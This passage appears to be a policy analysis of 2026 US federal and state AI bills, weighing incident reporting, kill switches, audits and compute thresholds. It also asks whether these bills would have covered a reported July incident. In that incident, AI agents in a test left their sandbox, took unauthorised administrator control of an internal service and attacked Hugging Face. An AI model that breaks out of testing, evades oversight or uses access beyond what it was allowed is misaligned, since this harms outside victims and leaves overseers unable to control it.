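If the attack was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 23 July. By then, the company had told Hugging Face and the public.

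An earlier report could have been more useful. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, its internal software service. If that was already a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the people in charge did not yet understand what they were seeing, and the bill does not specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline.

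Officials would also have needed to act on it. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but has no deadline, and the bill does not require anyone to warn possible victims. The most useful consequence would probably have been a special assessment, which the Under Secretary can order for a very large developer after an incident. An emergency order would have been hard to justify, because the bill's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight only if they could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

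### The other bills

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is narrower than the FRONTIER Act but much clearer about behaviour during training. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in June and was its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a Democrat, on the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Lieu's office described the bill as a response to the July attack.

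Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before companies can sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By contrast, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at the government's standards institute, NIST, for collecting reports of AI flaws. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would also be voluntary for developers.

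| Bill | Stage | Who checks | Binding on developers? | Would it have covered the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Developers, auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes | Probably, as a loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 | Developers; the Commerce Department can investigate | Yes | Almost certainly, if the department had designated the models |
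| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Companies; the Department of Homeland Security can investigate | Yes | Probably not |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Before the Senate | The Department of Energy | Yes | Probably not, because it tests models before sale |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Before the House | Anyone who reports a flaw | No | Only if someone chose to report it |

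Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would have seven days to report behaviour that shows a model trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access, even if the attempt fails. OpenAI, for example, would have had to report its agent's failed attack on Artifactory in May once it learned of it.

The bill has a narrow exclusion for tests. It applies only if the evaluation was designed to produce the behaviour and was its only cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify, because ExploitGym was not designed to make agents attack outsiders.

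The bill would also require developers to report certain dangerous abilities, even if those abilities had not yet caused harm. Anthropic would have had to tell the government about Claude Mythos Preview within a week of concluding that the model could seriously help people attack important software. The clause on automated AI research is less useful because it covers only a model that speeds up such research "when unprompted", and companies usually prompt their research agents.

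Near misses count if luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. The clause describes cases like the malicious code that a maintainer refused during the UK government's tests, although somebody would still have to decide that the code posed a serious risk to public safety or national security.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover this incident. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The research model had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the exclusion still applied.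 Broadband Breakfast also asks whether the bill would cover an incident like this one.

Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude any new model, because the model earned nothing in the year before its release. Homeland Security could fix this in its required annual update of the definitions. Lieu could fix the larger problem by extending the bill to internal systems and limiting the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test, so that the power to shut a system down covers the period when it is often least restrained.

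Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the government its own evidence about a model, so it would not have to rely on the developer's. But a test before sale might never cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Department of Energy would also need strong containment and monitoring of its own, since agents in the UK government's tests misbehaved in much the same ways as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

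### Could the government find what a company did not report?

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. If a company did not report an incident, Commerce would have to learn of it from an auditor, a verifier, an employee or a victim. Only the largest frontier developers would need a verifier, and the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about California's law.

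The AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both provide for subpoenas and investigations. Adding the same powers to the FRONTIER Act would be simple and would not require officials to sit in on training runs.

A subpoena is useless if the records no longer exist. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers and the largest developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not require developers to keep the logs of their runs. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights and activity data only after it receives an emergency order. Anthropic found its three breaches by rereading old transcripts months later. Requiring developers to keep the logs of any run in which a model can use tools would cost them money for storage, but much less than paying people to read all the logs as they came in.

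### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. It also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of better algorithms. These provisions conflict because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms improve threefold. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Both figures are below the threshold, though the model would be just as dangerous. The real rate is uncertain, but the number of operations needed will fall. Raising the threshold makes sense if many harmless models cross it, so the Under Secretary should be able to raise or lower it.

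The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold by the cost of computing, at $100 million in market prices. Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour. At full speed, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million, so a developer could use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. If the price halved, the developer could use twice as many. The bill would therefore cover fewer models as computing became cheaper, unless Homeland Security adjusted the definition.

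The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves the Commerce Department to set thresholds based on what models can do. These thresholds are more closely related to danger than computing thresholds are, and would cover a small model trained on a large one's outputs. But a developer cannot know for certain what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, so it might not realise that the law applied. A better rule would cover a model that passed either a computing threshold or a capability threshold, because developers could plan for the computing threshold and the capability threshold would cover small but dangerous models.

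### Trade secrets and the incentive to look away

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, security and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Monitoring is one of these mechanisms, so a company could redact most of what it says about monitoring. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but a company could safely tell the public what share of tool-using runs it monitors and how quickly staff respond to alerts.

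The bill provides some protection against excessive secrecy by requiring developers to justify each redaction and send the government the full text. Federal and state officials can also ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in verifiers' reports. Extending that review to frameworks would let officials challenge a company that redacted everything about its monitoring.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that reads its transcripts carefully will find more incidents, and each one may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act does not protect companies that report, and several state attorneys general could receive the same report. A company that never looked would have no incidents to report, though its verifier might criticise it for not looking.

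To reassure developers, the AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The company could still be held liable on evidence from other sources. Hugging Face, for example, could not have relied on OpenAI's report in a lawsuit, but it could have used its own records of the break-in.

Aviation and medicine have long used similar protections to encourage people to report mistakes, but this version may go too far because it also bars governments from using the information to regulate the developer. Governments could still use it to prevent a risk to public safety, but a company might argue that this exception covers only urgent threats, not a new rule about its sandboxes. Congress could keep the ban on using reports in lawsuits and let regulators learn from them.

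The bill could also produce more reports than officials can read. OpenAI found many cases of unwanted behaviour when it reviewed millions of runs, and a single run might contain dozens of attempts to get around a safeguard. The Commerce Department would probably need to let companies group minor cases and report serious ones individually.

Neither bill fully solves the problem that a company can report only what it notices. The FRONTIER Act uses verifiers to address it, while the AI Incident Reporting Act makes it safer for companies to admit what their monitoring has found. A stronger bill would combine these approaches and add a basic duty to log and review runs in which a model can use code, tools or a network. Failing to do so would itself be a violation, so a company could not reduce its legal risk by monitoring less.

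## How have lawmakers framed and received the idea?

Lawmakers from both US parties have backed government tests of frontier models, incident reports and off switches. Few have publicly argued for monitoring models during training, and by early December 2026 Congress had not required any of these measures. California's legislature went furthest in 2024, when it passed a bill whose requirements began before training, but the governor vetoed it.

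The way lawmakers describe the danger partly explains this. Some think of a model as a product and want someone to test it before it goes on sale. Lawmakers who fear losing control of a model have reason to want testing to start earlier, because a model can already act on its own during training, but even they have mostly written bills about products.

### What supporters say

Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mostly talks about testing. In a speech on 21 July 2026, he said the most advanced systems "deserve a higher standard of security before they are widely deployed" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). His Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of those systems.

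Testing AI models before release is easy to defend because people already expect it of cars and medicines. But the test comes late if a company has already been using the model in-house for months. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, made this complaint after METR's risk report on internal agents. It argued that virtually every AI bill in Congress was about evaluating models before public release, and that Congress should require independent assessments inside the companies. The complaint is less fair now that the FRONTIER Act covers internal use.

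Warner's bill would leave incident reporting voluntary. He compares this to aviation, where companies report problems so that everyone can learn from them. But American airlines must also notify the government of an accident immediately, and federal investigators then look for the cause. The experts who advised California's governor on frontier AI in 2025 recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

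Other lawmakers say the government cannot see what companies are building. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, said Washington was "essentially flying blind" about how fast companies were handing AI research over to AI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. His Republican co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, wanted to give federal evaluators "the visibility" they needed. Their argument is close to the one for monitoring, since officials would learn about models while companies were still working on them.

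Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let evaluators ask a developer how much of its research no human had reviewed, though Harrigan's office stressed that taking part would remain voluntary. The figures would describe a whole company's work over months. They would help evaluators judge how close the company was to automating its research, but they would not reveal a single incident, such as an agent breaking out of a sandbox one night in July.

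National security arguments appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the testing bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal "pretty modest" and said its purpose was "tracking the national security risks", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Warner worries that hostile countries could steal a frontier model and repurpose it. That risk is a better reason to protect the weights than to monitor a model's behaviour. Officials who see monitoring as a national security issue may also want to keep more of what they learn secret.

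Lawmakers began to talk much more about losing control of AI after the July attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they wanted a vote on their existing bill. That bill covers tests before sale, so it might not have applied to the research model behind most of the attack.

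Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, warned that a model able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control. His AI Emergency Button Act applies to companies that want to sell an advanced model in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said such a model "has got to have a kill switch". But a model would most likely escape control inside the company that was developing it.

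Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has drawn a more consistent conclusion by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A ban on building such systems would have to apply to training, so enforcing it would require a good deal of monitoring, including testing checkpoints during the run.

"Trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan liked to say about arms treaties with the Soviet Union, is more popular with policy experts than with members of Congress. The Carnegie Endowment used it as the title of its report on California's SB 53. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, used similar language when she called for developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". The phrase suits laws built on companies' own frameworks, though checking whether a company kept a vague promise may reveal little.

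### What opponents say

The most common objection is that rules would slow American companies down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender reports. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, an interview with Warner, describes other opponents who think any restriction would hand China the lead. President Trump has claimed that China will do nothing to hold back its own AI companies.

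The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. A company that needed an official's approval before every training run could lose weeks. If it only had to log its runs and keep someone on call to stop them, it would pay for storage and staff but would not have to wait. Weak monitoring can also cause delays, as when OpenAI had to pause some of its work after the July attack. A Chinese agency would probably gain more from stealing a frontier model's weights than from an American logging rule.

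Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objects that lawmakers do not yet understand the technology and may regulate far too much of it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair question about a bill that defines AI products loosely. It has less force against a duty on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, because a doctor's software would be far below that threshold.

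Trump said on 14 September that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Laws against hacking apply to break-ins, and Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement. But prosecutors step in after an attack, and hacking offences generally require intent to gain access. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in. A victim could sue for negligence instead, which gives developers some reason to be careful. But the victim would have to prove what the developer knew or should have known, and the developer has most of the logs.

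The president has also encouraged what he calls "self-policing". In September, he and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes the reply of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, that technology executives cannot be left to regulate themselves. Her example was Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the concern that advanced chips may have reached China. That may be a good reason to distrust Nvidia on exports, but it has little to do with how developers monitor their models. The summer's incidents support her view better. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic did not notice its oldest breach for about three months.

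Finally, opponents of state laws say that companies cannot follow different rules in each state. This is a more serious problem for training than for products. A company can offer one chatbot in Texas and another in California, but it trains a model once, so a single run would have to satisfy every state. If one state required developers to keep their logs for two years and another for five, they could keep them for five, but they could not comply with both states if one required them to keep the logs and the other required them to delete them for privacy reasons.

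The states have so far avoided such conflicts by copying one another. The objection also supports having one federal rule rather than none. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, backers of a bill against Trump's order on state AI laws say states have been "leading the charge" because the federal government has offered no safeguards.

### From the 2023 order to the state laws

The federal government once required reports on training runs. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order used the threshold of 10^26 operations that later appeared in state laws. Officials would have learned about a run before it started, which no state law ensures, but the order did not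 require developers to monitor what their models did.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Congress therefore never voted on the duty, and Trump could cancel the order without Congress, as he did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Trump signed a new executive order on AI in June 2026. Sen. Mark Warner called it a rehash of proposals from 2023 and said the administration had discovered "the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", in his office's *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026). By August, the White House had a framework for reviewing frontier models under Executive Order 14409. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes this as a voluntary review before release. Biden's order had been compulsory and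 had covered training, so the new framework restored only part of what Trump had cancelled.

California tried to go further than Biden. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed security against theft, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

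The earlier bill's penalties were large too. A developer whose model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could have owed 10% of what it had spent on computing power, and 30% for a repeat offence, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. For a run that used $100 million of computing power, that would be $10 million and then $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

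Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. His objections were more about which models the bill covered and how strictly it regulated them than about when its duties began. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his worry about smaller models was evidently not decisive. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

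After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness and compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. Wiener based SB 53 on this advice. The Assembly committee accepted that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" and gave this as a reason for having companies send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. So California's lawmakers kept the argument for acting before release, but SB 53 required companies to describe whatever safeguards they chose, where SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training.

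Amendments weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. They removed outside audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also excused false statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others wanted further changes.

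The recorded votes are hard to interpret. The state Senate approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 before the bill was amended in September 2025, so the vote does not show what senators thought of the final duties on internal use. The Assembly committee voted 10 to 0 for a stricter version than the final law, which suggests that at least that committee would have supported stronger requirements.

New York's lawmakers made a similar compromise. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To win the governor's approval, they dropped the ban, cut the penalties to a tenth of those amounts and adopted most of California's text, but kept their 72-hour reporting deadline. These changes may even have strengthened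 the law's coverage of models before release, because the ban would have applied only at release, while California's text includes duties on internal use.

### Congress in 2025 and 2026

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected that attempt in 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to a statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* says that opposition among Republicans doomed the effort. The vote shows that very few senators wanted to displace state laws without replacing them, though the 99 who rejected the attempt did not necessarily want duties like California's.

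In March 2026, the White House published its own plan for a national AI law, asking Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these goals concerns what a model does before its release. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that the plan exposed disagreements among Republicans over how AI affects voters and children.

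Bills on child safety have done much better than bills on frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved one on age checks and chatbots in the spring, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote another with the Democrat Brian Schatz. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports that it also had unanimous support. Many lawmakers are willing to regulate AI when the harm is familiar and involves a product that families use, but a research model that no customer has seen is harder to explain to voters.

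Cruz worked with Klobuchar and the Republican Senate majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about severe AI risks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week.

Their draft centred on a "duty of care", which means that a developer must take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters, senators were considering these powers and limits:

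- The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- If the government wanted to block the release of a model it thought unsafe, the company could fight the decision in a federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the risks.

A duty of care could have covered training, depending on how the senators defined "reasonable" and "harm", but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. A Secretary who asked for proof in the week of OpenAI's 27 June alert, for example, might have wanted to know why staff had let the test continue and whether a reasonable developer would have done the same. But the powers to test products and block releases suggest that the senators were thinking mainly about models headed for public release.

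Warner called the draft well-intentioned but thought it focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he told Reuters. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the draft's duty to prevent harm, but the senators were still changing the text and he may have seen a different version.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that no committee would take up a bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was "frustrated" that the two parties had not agreed on the text.

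Meanwhile, two senators tried to pass their own bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Kennedy sought consent for his kill-switch bill on 16 September. Paul objected and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. On 29 September, Warner sought consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

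These failures are weak evidence of how most senators would have voted, since a single objection was enough to cause each one. Cruz's objection does not prove that he opposes safety laws in general. He was still negotiating one with Klobuchar and may have wanted to protect his own bill or his committee's control of the subject. But his objection mattered more than Paul's because he chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department.

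Trump made a deal less likely. In mid-September, he called the idea that AI would take over the world "a HOAX", and Reuters took his remarks about existing laws to mean that he might not sign new ones. Thune disagreed at least in part, saying that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. Republicans were therefore divided, though most of their leaders wanted to go slowly.

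### Which duties have support in both parties?

The table lists the main proposals with sponsors or negotiators from both parties and shows whether lawmakers wrote each one before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Duty | Backers | Would it apply before release? | Did it exist before the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports (FRONTIER Act) | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Yes, including internal use | Yes, as a draft |
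| Government tests (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Yes, but only before sale | Yes |
| Ability to shut systems down (AI Kill Switch Act) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Hardly, because it depends on earlier revenue | Not publicly |
| Data on automated AI research (Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act) | Whitesides (Democrat), Harrigan (Republican) | Yes, but voluntarily | Not publicly |
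| Duty of care (Senate draft) | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | Unclear | Not publicly |

None of these proposals would directly require developers to monitor training runs. Members of both parties agree more readily on having someone check a developer's work than on what the developer should have to monitor. That may be because audits are familiar and let Congress leave the technical details to others.

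The summer's incidents changed lawmakers' speeches more than their bills. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) shows that Trahan and Obernolte's 269-page discussion draft already included safety frameworks, twice-yearly audits and incident reports weeks before the first break-in by OpenAI's agents. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which had no Democratic sponsor, also came out in June.

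Warner introduced his testing bill on 21 July, the same day that OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The prepared text of his speech that day does not mention the attack. By September, he was warning Reuters that swarms of agents might "jump the fence" and take over a bank or a water system.

Some new bills followed the incidents, but the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack its sponsors cited. Whitesides also mentioned systems that had broken out of their tests, but his bill is about measuring automated research. A bill written around the July attack would have dealt with logs, alerts and who has to stop a run.

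The FRONTIER Act may be changing more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is expanding the bill's rules on incidents and would add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Companies do that work in-house, so the changes would strengthen the part of the bill that applies before release. It is unclear how much the changes are due to the incidents and how much to the election, which gave her party more leverage.

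### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about rogue agents. An AP-NORC poll from September is a little clearer, with 64% of Americans saying that AI was developing too fast. Neither poll included a question about whether the government should monitor training.

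According to AP, the leading proposals in December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Of these, continuous evaluation would matter most before release, if it covered models still in training or used only inside the company. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to combine or whether a federal law should override state laws.

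Lawmakers were also arguing over who should write AI legislation. Some Democrats wanted a special committee on AI, while several incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. It would depend on its members' contacts in companies and government to investigate, because a caucus has no power to demand a developer's logs.

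Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her plan to override only the weaker state laws should win over Democrats who want to protect the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it gives companies less of the uniformity that drew many Republicans to a federal law. The bill could end up with stronger provisions but less chance of passing.

Democrats cannot pass such a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and they would have to persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If every member voted, that would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11. Persuading four Republican senators seems feasible, since Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have all backed some kind of AI safety bill. Getting 11 to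 support the same text would be much harder.

Lawmakers could try to avoid a veto by adding AI rules to a bill that the president needs. Members of both parties were already trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. A short provision requiring incident reports or logs would fit into such a bill more easily than a new system of licensed verifiers.

Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. These states could copy Illinois' audit law with little new drafting. A state that wanted to require developers to monitor training runs would have to write that requirement itself, and Congress might override it before it took effect.
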